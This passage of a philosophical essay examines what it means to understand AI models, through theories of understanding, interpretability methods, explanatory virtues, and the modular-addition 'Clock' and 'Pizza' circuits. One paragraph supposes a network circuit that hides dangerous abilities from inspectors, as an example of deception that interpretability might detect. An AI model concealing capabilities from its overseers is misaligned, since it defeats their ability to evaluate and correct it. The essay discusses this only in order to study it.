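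The manager who has only heard that "Lyon did it" might show the third and fifth abilities from memory, but he would fail on the Milan case. Engineers with only a steering vector would do no better, because they would have to make another vector for Italian before they could say anything about Milan. Hills allows that people can have these abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require others.

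Emily Sullivan objects that abilities don't distinguish understanding from ordinary knowledge, because knowledge requires them too. For example, a driver knows that a traffic light is red only if she would have believed something else had it been green, which is already an ability. Sullivan may be right, but whether knowledge requires abilities doesn't affect whether the right abilities are enough for understanding.

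Stephen Grimm's version is the closest to Woodward's. He thinks that people who understand a system can anticipate how a change in one part would lead, or fail to lead, to changes in other parts. He compares what is in their minds to a "mobile" map, whose variables can take different values. When one value changes, the person can follow the effects along the map's arrows to the other variables. On this view, the ability to anticipate changes comes from having the right kind of map.

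Daniel Wilkenfeld sets a lower standard. He thinks a person understands something if she could make small changes to her mental representation of it and get one that lets her draw useful inferences about the thing or manipulate it. How useful the new representation must be depends on the conversation. A teacher can truly say that a ten-year-old understands the geography of Scotland, even though a committee hiring a geography professor could truly deny it. In an undemanding conversation, the engineers who steer the chatbot could count as understanding it, because they have a mental representation in which more of v means more French, and they can adjust it to work out how much v to add.

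Kelp replies that almost any picture would satisfy Wilkenfeld's account. He imagines someone who invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant evolved from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the ocean. She can vary the story and correct small slips in it, but it has not helped her understand elephants. Wilkenfeld could answer that her inferences have to work for real elephants, and they wouldn't. Kelp anticipates this by supposing that the story is true by an absurd coincidence. But then it is no longer clear that the case counts against Wilkenfeld's account in particular. The storyteller is right by luck, like the dyslexic reader of the Comanche history, and every theory of understanding has to decide how to treat luck.

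Even Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, holds that understanding requires a representation of a successful explanation and the ability to use it to form rational intentions in a wide range of conditions. So fewer ability theorists than one might expect defend the view that control alone is understanding. Accounts of practical understanding come closest to that view.

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart says that someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for their purposes, and deserve credit for having acquired those skills. He insists on skills because some abilities, such as sharp eyesight, take no learning. Sharp eyesight helps a person see more of an X-ray, but it doesn't give them a better understanding of it. A radiologist who has learned to spot tumours understands it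 better, even if she can't describe her method. On Stuart's view, chemists who handled combustion skilfully had pragmatic understanding even while they believed in phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist.

This fits some work on steering rather well. An engineer who has tried vectors at every layer, and has learned how strongly to apply them before the text becomes incoherent, has a skill that a colleague can benefit from by running her script but does not himself have. The credit requirement is harder to accept. If the colleague suddenly had all her skill and no memory of practising, he could do everything with the chatbot that she can, and it would be odd to deny that he understood it as well as she did. Bengson also holds that practical understanding is an achievement, but he identifies it with an intellectual grasp of a method. Stuart replies that scientists often master a method before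 they can state its steps.

A coherence theorist could grant nearly all of this. A concert pianist has superb control over a piano and may have no idea how the hammers work. She and the piano tuner understand the instrument in different ways. Engineers who steer a model can likewise control it skillfully without understanding how it works. Stuart himself distinguishes pragmatic understanding from the explanatory and objectual kinds. He argues that those kinds often depend on pragmatic understanding, because grasping an explanation is itself a skill, but he doesn't argue that pragmatic understanding is enough for them.

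### The agent who knows everything and does nothing

Kelp's more ambitious objection is that understanding doesn't require abilities. He describes an agent who makes no inferences or predictions and couldn't if it tried, but doesn't need to because it already knows everything, including what follows from what. Kelp finds it plausible that such an agent also understands everything. If so, understanding can't require the ability to manipulate representations.

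People drawn to ability theories can reply by rejecting Kelp's step from knowing everything to understanding everything. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they already doubt that any amount of knowledge adds up to understanding, so they have no reason to accept the step. This reply saves their position, but it won't persuade anyone who shares Kelp's intuition.

A better reply may be that the agent knows the answer to every what-if question about every system, including what would happen under interventions that nobody will ever make. The case therefore doesn't support the view that understanding is possible without such answers. It suggests only that an agent who already knew them all would not need to work any of them out. People can't know them all in advance, so for people the ability to work them out is most of what matters.

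Kelp's own theory also gives ability a role. He says that the greatest possible understanding of a phenomenon is fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge of it, and that lesser degrees of understanding approximate this. But whether it is true to say that someone "understands" the phenomenon depends on whether she knows enough to perform some task set by the context.

### A model of what depends on what

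Dellsén's account in *Beyond Explanation* takes something from both sides. He says that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the network of dependence relations it stands in. A causal diagram is one example of such a model. How well someone understands the phenomenon depends on how accurate and comprehensive their model is, and what counts as "sufficient" depends on the context.

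Like coherence theorists, Dellsén treats connections as central to understanding. But his connections are in the world, so the neatness of a story about a resentful ex-colleague doesn't count towards understanding. Like ability theorists, he would expect someone who understands a system to be good at what-if questions, because answering them requires a model of what depends on what. But he doesn't define understanding by how well someone answers them, so Kelp's passive agent would count as understanding.

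Dellsén also counts knowing what a phenomenon does not depend on as part of understanding it. This is how he accounts for Galileo's argument, which shows that the rate of fall is independent of weight without explaining anything about falling. On his account, when researchers ablate part of a network and nothing changes, the result adds to their understanding, provided that the part really is irrelevant and no other part has compensated for its loss.

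Accuracy and comprehensiveness can conflict, because a model may have to simplify to cover more or leave a lot out to avoid every falsehood. Dellsén thinks that a gain in one can be worth a loss in the other, but he doesn't say how large the gain must be, so we can't use his account to decide which of two imperfect circuit diagrams gives the better understanding.

Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, complain that a diagram of arrows can be accurate and still miss what scientists most want to know. They use a standard model of predators and prey. If x is the number of hares and y is the number of lynxes, then

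dx/dt = ax − bxy and dy/dt = cxy − gy,

where a is the natural growth rate of the hares, b is the rate at which lynxes kill them, c is how much the lynxes gain from the hares they eat and g is the rate at which lynxes die. A diagram could show correctly that each population affects the other. It would not show that the two rise and fall in cycles, with the lynxes following the hares. Linnemann and Michels suggest repairing Dellsén's account with help from Woodward, by letting the variables take many values and recording how much each one changes the next. They also want scientists to know where their models stop being reliable.

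The same holds for the chatbot. It is true that the country and the language of the message both influence the reply language, but this doesn't help anyone who needs to know how long a message must be before its language has more influence than the country.

### Ten switches

In a small case, we can count how much more a connected account lets people do. Suppose a box has a lamp and ten switches, each up or down, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings. Inside the box, current can reach the lamp by two routes, one through switches 1 and 2 and the other through switches 3 to 10 in order. The lamp lights if every switch on at least one route is up. At present switches 1 and 2 are up, the rest are down, and the lamp is lit. That leaves 1,023 other settings, and for each one we can ask whether the lamp would be lit.

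Ann has flipped switch 1 and seen the lamp go out. Ben has flipped each switch in turn, putting it back each time, and found that only switches 1 and 2 affect the lamp. Cleo has tried every setting and memorised the results. Dora has never touched the box, but she has the wiring diagram and can see how the switches are set.

| | What-if questions answered | Natural guess about the rest | Settings the guess gets right |
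|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 of 1,023 | lit when switch 1 is up | 767 of 1,024 |
| Ben | 10 of 1,023 | lit when 1 and 2 are both up | 1,021 of 1,024 |
| Cleo | 1,023 of 1,023 | no guess needed | 1,024 of 1,024 |
| Dora | 1,023 of 1,023 | no guess needed | 1,024 of 1,024 |

Ann's guess is right 75 per cent of the time, but always guessing "off" would do almost as well, because the lamp is off in 765 of the settings. She can control the lamp as things stand, but she has hardly any idea what would happen if conditions were different.

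Ben predicts almost perfectly, scoring 99.7 per cent on the test, but he is wrong about how the box works. He thinks switches 3 to 10 do nothing, because none of them does anything by itself. If he had to guarantee that the lamp stayed off, he would just put switch 1 down, and he could not tell from his score that the lamp would come on if someone later put switches 3 to 10 all up.

The table shows no difference between Cleo and Dora. They are like the two engineers who can both forecast the chatbot's language, though only one has a diagram of the mechanism. But suppose an electrician adds a wire inside the box, from the point between switches 1 and 2 to the point between switches 6 and 7. Dora can work out that the lamp will also light when switches 2 to 6 are up, whatever the positions of the others. Cleo can't, because her results would have been the same if switches 3 to 10 had been in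 a different order along their route. Her knowledge covers every change to the settings but none to the wiring. For a chatbot, changes to the wiring include retraining and repairs that weaken one link.

Cleo's method also quickly becomes impractical as switches are added. With 20 switches she would have to memorise more than a million results, and with 300 there would be more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Dora would only need a longer diagram. Wilkenfeld's later work treats understanding in roughly this way, as having information in a compressed form that one can unpack when needed. A language model's input alone has far more than 300 parts, so nobody will ever understand one, or control it in all circumstances, by trying every possibility.

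### Prediction against understanding in neuroscience

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2021 that better prediction and better understanding don't always go together in computational neuroscience. One of her examples is a 1986 method that uses the activity of neurons in the motor cortex to work out where an arm is about to move. Each neuron fires most for movement in a particular direction. The method weights that direction by how strongly the neuron is firing, then adds up the results for all the neurons. It is easy to see how the method works, and it performs better than its false assumptions would suggest. A neural network that other researchers trained for a similar task in 2012 predicts accurately, but it is opaque.

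Chirimuuta says that even if neuroscientists could write out all of the newer model's equations, there would be too many terms for them to see how changing one would affect the behaviour of the whole. Her point is close to de Regt's idea of intelligibility, and it implies that interpretability tools might succeed completely and still not restore the understanding that was lost.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that she conflates understanding a model with using it to understand the brain. They grant that simple models are easier to understand. But neuroscientists want to understand brains, and half-understanding a good model may help them more than fully understanding a poor one. Crook and Kästner imagine a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. One scientist predicts it by adding two quantities, which he can do perfectly in his head, but his predictions are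 bad. Another uses a weighted sum of four factors. She sometimes muddles the weights and always forgets the fifth factor, but her predictions are fairly good. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, the second scientist understands the system better.

This is a rather quick argument against Chirimuuta. The example shows only that the second scientist predicts better, and the dispute is about whether predicting better amounts to understanding better. She seems to understand better partly because her model includes more of the factors that matter. An equally accurate black box, with no factors she could name, would not give the same impression.

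Their example from research on working memory is more convincing. Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks with and without a mechanism for short-term changes in connection strength. Both kinds could hold on to information despite distractions, but those with the mechanism coped better when they lost connections, and their activity looked more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned something about what depends on this mechanism by changing a complicated model that they did not fully understand.

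Crook and Kästner's main distinction is less helpful to interpretability researchers, because these researchers want to understand the network itself and so can't set its complexity aside. Their closest equivalent to a simple model is a circuit diagram or an attribution graph, and Chirimuuta's worry applies to both. An account of a large network that included every weight would predict its behaviour perfectly, because it would be the network, but no one could follow it. An account that someone can follow has to leave things out, and may then go wrong in the way that Ben does. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a network can be described both briefly and accurately.

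### A difference of kind or of degree?

Much of the disagreement between ability theorists and coherence theorists such as Kvanvig and Elgin is about degree. Ann can answer one what-if question about the box, which is enough if the task is to put the light out, while Dora can answer them all. It makes little difference whether we say that Ann understands the box slightly or that she doesn't yet understand it. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, distinguish the minimum someone needs to count as understanding from the ideal she can keep approaching. A coherence theorist who denies that steering is understanding may just be setting the minimum higher than an ability theorist would.

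Ability theorists also have their own reasons to want a connected account. Ann or Ben answers one more question with each intervention, but every extra switch doubles the number of questions. So coherence theorists are right that trying interventions one by one won't produce an understanding of a large system, and ability theorists can agree, because it won't produce the abilities either.

A barometer predicts storms without causing them, however, and greater accuracy would not make it a cause. Similarly, a probe that flagged every French reply without error would still not show what the replies depend on. Woodward and Dellsén, neither of whom is a coherence theorist, would both agree. A steering vector that works does show something the replies depend on, even if it shows little more.

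Coherence theorists and ability theorists also disagree about someone who knows all the answers but not how they connect. Cleo would be such a person if she had unlimited memory and had also tried every possible rewiring of the box. A coherence theorist would say she still had only a long list, while an ability theorist would say she had nothing left to understand. No human could be in her position unaided, but an engineer might come close with a machine that correctly answered any what-if question about the chatbot.

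## What kind of explanation does mechanistic interpretability claim to give?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know which parts of the chatbot's network produce its replies and how those parts work together. This is different from having a machine that correctly answers every what-if question about the chatbot, though such a machine would be very useful. Philosophers disagree about what an explanation of the network's workings must contain, and some doubt that anyone can give one.

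### Explaining the system as a whole

Many researchers in explainable AI look for the right method for each situation. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a slightly higher income. A doctor who wants to see which details mattered most in one diagnosis might use LIME, which makes many small changes to the patient's data and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call this approach "divide and conquer". They grant that it is useful, but argue that no number of such explanations would add up to an account of how a trained system works as a whole.

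One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match online images with their accompanying text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the most influential part of the picture would point to the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures and to text. This finding explains why the label can mislead CLIP and lets people predict that other labels will work too.

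The example is a reason to look inside a model, but not quite a reason to explain all of it, since one fact about some of CLIP's neurons was enough. Kästner and Crook ask for much more. They want "holistic" explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained model. A graph of how a model's average output changes with one input covers the whole model in a sense, but it isn't holistic, because it leaves out everything between input and output.

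To get holistic explanations, Kästner and Crook recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms. Biologists break an organism's behaviour into smaller tasks, look for the parts that carry out each task, and sometimes try to rebuild the behaviour from those parts. The clothing chain's engineers could divide the chatbot's choice of reply language into recognising the language of the message, recognising the country under discussion, and weighing the two against each other. Once they had found the parts responsible, they could set the weights of a small network by hand and see whether it made the same choices as the chatbot, including the bad ones. One worry is that biologists have used these strategies on the brain for decades and still don't understand it. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers have much fuller access to a network than to a brain, and that developers could build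 networks that are easier to study.

This is close to what coherence theorists ask for. Kästner and Crook complain that the results of separate methods "often stand unconnected", and the knowledge of the student who memorised the textbook has the same fault. But Kästner and Crook want connections between parts of the network rather than between beliefs. They want these connections largely because they expect a connected account to improve prediction and control, so an ability theorist could agree with nearly everything they say.

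In practice, explaining a network "as a whole" also requires less than the phrase suggests. Kästner and Crook accept that researchers need not explain a network down to its individual weights, and that a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough. Their main success story is a circuit that detects curves in the first five layers of an image classifier. The explanation of this circuit gives a connected account of one capability but doesn't cover most of the classifier.

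### Four conditions

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as seeking explanations that meet four conditions.

- They must be model-level, meaning that they are about the network itself. A chatbot also includes ordinary software, for example to pick each word from the probabilities that the network computes. If a web developer had added a rule that sends some customers a French template, a mechanistic explanation would not mention it.
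- They must be ontic, meaning that they refer to real things. It is no good saying that a pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed it, since there is no aether.
- They must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that they follow the causes step by step to the effect, without gaps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a law but no mechanism. The mechanism is that the heated atoms vibrate more and move further apart. Correlations don't count either, and nor do purposes, such as the heart's purpose of pumping blood.
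- They must be falsifiable, meaning that they make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" makes none.

A probe fails the third condition. The engineers' steering vector also fails it, because it leaves out all the steps between the change and the reply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't mean this as criticism, since they think other kinds of interpretability may be just as useful. They also say the field's focus on models rather than whole systems is a historical accident.

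Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a record of every multiplication and addition the network performs on one input meets all four conditions. They call this record the "straightforward explanation". But, like a list of every weight, it would be too long for anyone to follow. So someone could have an explanation that is mechanistic by this definition and still not understand the network.

### The explanation inside the network

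Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that researchers discover explanations rather than invent them. A network that performs well on new inputs must have learned regularities from its training data, and they regard its internal mechanisms as an implicit explanation of what it does. This explanation consists of computations over representations. They take their test for a representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents France if it carries information about France, the network uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent. Researchers could check the last condition by patching the pattern into the network's activations while it processes a question about Leeds and seeing whether it treats Leeds as French.

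It is a little odd to call a mechanism an explanation, because a mechanism is what an explanation describes. Someone can own a clock without understanding how its gears move the hands. But the phrase has a sensible point behind it, which is that if there is a fact about how the network reaches its answers, an account of it can be wrong even when it predicts every answer correctly.

Under one definition of explanatory faithfulness, an explanation is faithful over some range of inputs to the extent that the activations it specifies closely match the model's actual activations at every layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the final outputs match.

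Suppose a network adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. It might keep a running total, so that for n = 4 it computes 1, 3, 6 and 10. Or it might use the formula n(n + 1)/2, multiplying 4 by 5 to get 20 and then halving it. Both methods give the same answer for every n, so if the network keeps a running total, an explanation based on the formula is still behaviourally faithful. But it isn't explanatorily faithful, because the network never computes 20 when n = 4.

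Nobody has the ideal explanation to compare an account with, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Its defenders say it would be a miracle for our best theories to predict new observations so well if they were not roughly true. Similarly, if an account of a network correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions on the representations have the expected effects, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the account were badly wrong.

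Successful predictions are a good reason to trust a well-tested account. They are a weaker reason to accept Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that each network contains only one ideal explanation, since a detailed account and a rough one could both predict successfully. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that people can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision, using a chosen measure of precision. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee understanding either, since a record of every multiplication in the network would be perfectly faithful but might not help anyone understand how the network works.

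### What makes one explanation better than another

Good explanations must therefore differ from that record in some other way. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects "explanatory virtues" from several traditions in the philosophy of science and treats them as signs that an explanation is true.

| Virtue | What it requires | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic | follows causes step by step | essential |
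| Falsifiability | makes predictions that could fail | essential |
| Simplicity | says a lot in little space | most important |
| Fruitfulness | predicts data that nobody had when proposing it | most important |
| Being hard to vary | gets worse if anyone changes its details | most important |
| Accuracy | fits the data already collected | also counts |
| Precision | rules out many possible observations | also counts |
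| Descriptiveness | fits each observation taken singly | also counts |
| Power | makes narrow predictions about single observations | also counts |
| Co-explanation | accounts for actual observations occurring together | also counts |
| Unification | predicts which observations should occur together | also counts |
| Prior probability | is plausible given background theory | also counts |
| Consistency | contains no contradictions | also counts |
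| Lawfulness | appeals to general laws | also counts |

Unification is on the list of virtues but is not among the most important. Fit with other knowledge counts mainly through prior probability, which is also ranked lower. "Consistency" covers only contradictions within the explanation, not coherence with other knowledge. An appendix also considers fit with other knowledge in its test for ad hoc repairs. A hypothesis added to rescue an explanation is ad hoc if neither the original explanation nor background theory supports it.

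Their measure of co-explanation shows what unification adds. Suppose the chatbot replies in French half of the time and quotes euros half of the time. On one account, a single France feature causes both, so they always occur together. On another, two unrelated mechanisms are responsible. Both accounts give a French reply a probability of 1/2 and euros a probability of 1/2. For a French reply with prices in euros, however, the first account gives a probability of 1/2 and the second only 1/4. The measure is

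log [P(both) / (P(French) × P(euros))],

where each account supplies its own probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, the first account scores 1 when the engineers see such a reply, and the second scores 0. Unification is the average score to expect if the account is true. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed the same ratio in 1999 as a measure of coherence between beliefs, though he did not calculate it on the assumption that some explanation is true.

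Conspiracy theories can also score highly on this measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an analysis by Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo, who point out that such theories are unusually good at connecting separate facts. The engineer who blames everything on a resentful former colleague would get a high score too, but his explanation fails because it is easy to vary. If the chatbot started replying in Italian, he could say that the colleague had an Italian grandmother. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small change would raise the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity.

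So Ayonrinde and Jaburi have reason not to put unification first, but they think the field neglects it. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time and pay little attention to parts that several circuits share. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much more than naming beetles without asking how they evolved. They recommend looking for general laws about networks and for explanations that use the same building blocks for many tasks.

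A coherence theorist would welcome this advice but want more. Kvanvig and Elgin treat coherence as part of understanding, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat unification as evidence that an explanation is true. This difference matters less than it seems, because unified accounts are usually simpler, so someone who values simplicity will often choose a unified account anyway.

### More than one way to divide a network

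Much of this work assumes that a network has one correct division into parts, an assumption Williams and colleagues question. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders of different sizes often find that one feature in a small autoencoder corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one. Many treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the true parts of an animal. A mechanism can contain smaller mechanisms, and no level is more real than the others, so they reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that the field is reductionist. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

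This conflicts with the claim that each network contains a single ideal explanation, but it is compatible with requiring explanations to be faithful. There are many accurate maps of London, but one that puts the Tower in Hampstead is wrong for every purpose. Likewise, the engineers could accurately describe the chatbot using one France feature or twenty features for French towns. But if a feature has no effect on the reply language, a description that says it does is false at any level of detail.

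Williams and colleagues also argue that researchers need philosophical help to say what a mechanism is for. On a standard definition, to deceive someone is to cause a false belief intentionally, and it is controversial whether language models have intentions. Suppose researchers find one circuit that hides dangerous abilities from inspectors and another that withholds the home addresses of public figures. A researcher who looks only for suppressed information might call both deceptive, but developers should remove the first and probably keep the second. Even a researcher who understood each circuit perfectly could miss this difference unless they connected the circuits to facts about inspectors and privacy.

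### Understanding what a model is for

Páez contrasts understanding how a model works with functional understanding. He takes the distinction from psychologists, who illustrate it with an alarm clock. The clock beeps because a circuit connected the buzzer to a power source, and also because its owner wanted to wake up at seven. Someone can understand the second explanation without knowing anything about circuits. Similarly, a loan officer might understand what a credit model is for and which details of an application tend to affect its decisions.

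Functional understanding is easier to get, and people readily extend it to similar cases. Páez nevertheless thinks that to settle for it is partly to give up on explaining why a model does what it does, and to trust the model like an oracle. The patterns that a model relies on may hold in past data but not in future data, and someone who knows only which inputs go with which outputs has little warning of this. (Kästner and Crook's phrase "functional organisation" means something different, namely how the parts of a network work together. It belongs on the mechanistic side of Páez's contrast.)

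Páez therefore wants roughly what mechanistic interpretability researchers want, but he thinks they can't have it in the form they hope for. He holds that true causal explanations of deep networks' decisions are impossible in principle, because a network's internal state may consist of millions of values that depend on one another. He recommends simplified stand-in models instead. These can be useful despite their inaccuracies, just as a subway map that distorts distances still helps passengers if its lines and stations are right.

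Páez's "in principle" seems too strong. A large number of interdependent values makes explanation difficult, but Kästner and Crook point out that researchers look for patterns involving many values at once, and that such patterns often recur within a network. Páez also mentions the randomness in training, but training has finished by the time anyone explains a decision. His subway map example may even count against him, because the map accurately shows which stations are connected. A circuit diagram that leaves out a great deal can likewise accurately show which parts of a network depend on which others.

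### Doubts about the whole project

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technique has achieved it. She adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness, which they can often get in other ways. For example, an auditor can find out whether a lending model discriminates by studying its decisions and training data, without examining its internal workings.

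The first complaint is less of a problem for mechanistic interpretability than for the wider field, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definitions are at least precise enough for researchers to test an account of a network against its activations. The second complaint seems right about many cases, including the lending model. But auditors can't try every input, so they may miss problems they didn't think to test for. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed CLIP's vulnerability to paper labels. Krishnan's argument also doesn't apply to people who want to understand networks out of scientific curiosity.

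Emily Sullivan questions whether scientists need to understand the networks they use. A climate scientist whose program calculates factorials (such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) doesn't need to know how the program does it, and Sullivan thinks networks are similar. Her critics reply that factorials have a known definition, whereas nobody can write down the function that a network for reading handwritten digits is supposed to compute. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, it would have to cover 2⁷⁸⁴ cases, or about 10²³⁶. The critics accept Sullivan's claim for a weak sense of "understanding", in which a network helps if it predicts well or suggests ideas to investigate, but reject it for a strong sense that requires something close to a correct explanation. A scientist who doesn't know why a network predicts well can't rule out that it relies on an accidental correlation.

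The strong sense also sets a high standard for understanding networks. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks which normally learn to classify new images can also memorise a training set with randomly shuffled labels. Existing theory did not explain why the same networks don't memorise the real labels too, and a circuit diagram for one network would not explain it either. But the critics allow that researchers might understand why a particular network performs well before anyone has a general theory. Lacking that theory limits what researchers understand about networks in general, which is a good argument for seeking the general laws that Ayonrinde and Jaburi want.

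Demichelis (2024) makes the most sweeping objection in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* He thinks the hope of fully explaining deep networks rests on a mistake about language. When Plato defined man as a featherless biped, Diogenes brought him a plucked rooster, which also fit the definition. Demichelis follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that no rule determines how we apply a word, and that its meaning depends on the "language games" in which people use it. If we can't state the rule by which we call something a wolf, we shouldn't expect to extract one from a network that learned from our examples. He also borrows W. V. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit appears. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture. Similarly, a network whose training photographs all show wolves in snow may learn to apply "wolf" to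 the snow.

A mechanistic explanation doesn't have to supply a short, exact rule for recognising wolves, and Demichelis may well be right that none exists. The explanation describes what causes the network to answer "wolf", and that description can be true even if nobody can define the word. Similarly, a neuroscientist could find out how someone recognises faces without first defining a face.

Researchers are also better placed than Quine's linguist because they can show the network a wolf on a beach, or snow with no wolf in it, and can intervene on the feature itself. Researchers used artificial images in this way to rule out the possibility that the curve detectors responded only to particular curved objects. Some uncertainty will remain about what to call a feature, but testing can reduce it.

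A related worry, which is harder to answer, is that networks may use concepts people can't grasp at all, however good the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts" and admit that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if most of what matters in a network depends on them. They offer no argument against that possibility. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful, because scientists have often invented new concepts when they lacked the right ones. But they think researchers have to try dividing a given network into intelligible parts to find out how far they can.

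## What does a connected explanation of a network look like?

Researchers have divided several networks into understandable parts, and in the best cases they can also explain how the parts work together. The most thorough explanations are of tiny networks that do a single task. Explanations of large language models connect fewer of the parts and cover much less of the model's behaviour.

### Addition on a circle

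A five-hour night shift that starts at ten o'clock ends at three. This is addition modulo 12. Addition modulo p works the same way on a circle numbered from 0 to p − 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, include "attention" steps that move information from one part of the input to another. There are 12,769 possible questions, and the network saw 30 per cent of them in training. It soon answered those correctly but did badly on the rest, so it had evidently memorised the answers. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other questions rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed learning "grokking".

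From the finished network's weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues concluded that it adds in three steps.

1. It places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, which the network represents by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the positions of a and b into the position of their sum, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
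3. It gives each possible answer c a score, which is roughly the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the circles. For the right answer, every angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. For wrong answers the waves partly cancel.

These steps are easy to follow by hand with p = 7. For example, 5 + 4 is 9, or 2 modulo 7. On the circle with k = 1, the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and a sine of 0.87 + 0.09 = 0.97 (with rounding), which is the position of 2 on the circle. The scores below use the circles with k = 1 and k = 2.

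| Possible answer c | Wave with k = 1 | Wave with k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second wave widens the gap between the right answer and its closest rivals from 0.38 to 1.60. With p = 113, a single wave would be nearly useless, because the closest rivals would score 0.998. The trained network mainly used five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

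A formula with only these five waves accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The fit could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's error much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with values from simple wave formulas, the error rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change. This last test is especially convincing because it checks what the neurons compute and not only whether the network needs them.

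The account connects every stage of the calculation, from the input to the answer. It is more useful for predicting what happens when someone alters the network, and for understanding how the network learned, than for predicting the network's answers, which anyone who can add can do. Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. The circuit for adding on circles had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while accuracy on new questions hardly moved. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. Training included a penalty on large weights, and the new circuit could produce the answers with smaller ones.

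From accuracy alone, the network would have seemed to learn addition all at once. But this understanding came in hindsight, because the researchers had to know which five frequencies the finished network used before they could look for them earlier in training. They say they could not have predicted when accuracy would jump. The analysis also took a lot of manual work for a network that does only one task.

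Similar accounts now cover a few other networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the approach from modular addition to other group operations, such as combining rotations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures learned to use the same trigonometric identities.

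### A different method with the same answers

A network can place numbers on circles and add them correctly without using the method that Nanda and colleagues described. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza*, where they trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. The one with ordinary attention used Nanda and colleagues' method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other, whose attention they had fixed so that it did not vary with the input, used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

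The Pizza algorithm starts from the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and all three midpoints are on the same line through the centre. So the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on, without rotating anything.

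Unlike the Clock, the Pizza works less well when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, which is on every line. The midpoint between 2 and 8 is also the centre, even though 1 and 7 add up to 8 and 2 and 8 add up to 10. The Pizza's formula for the scores multiplies each wave by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which is small when a and b are nearly opposite.

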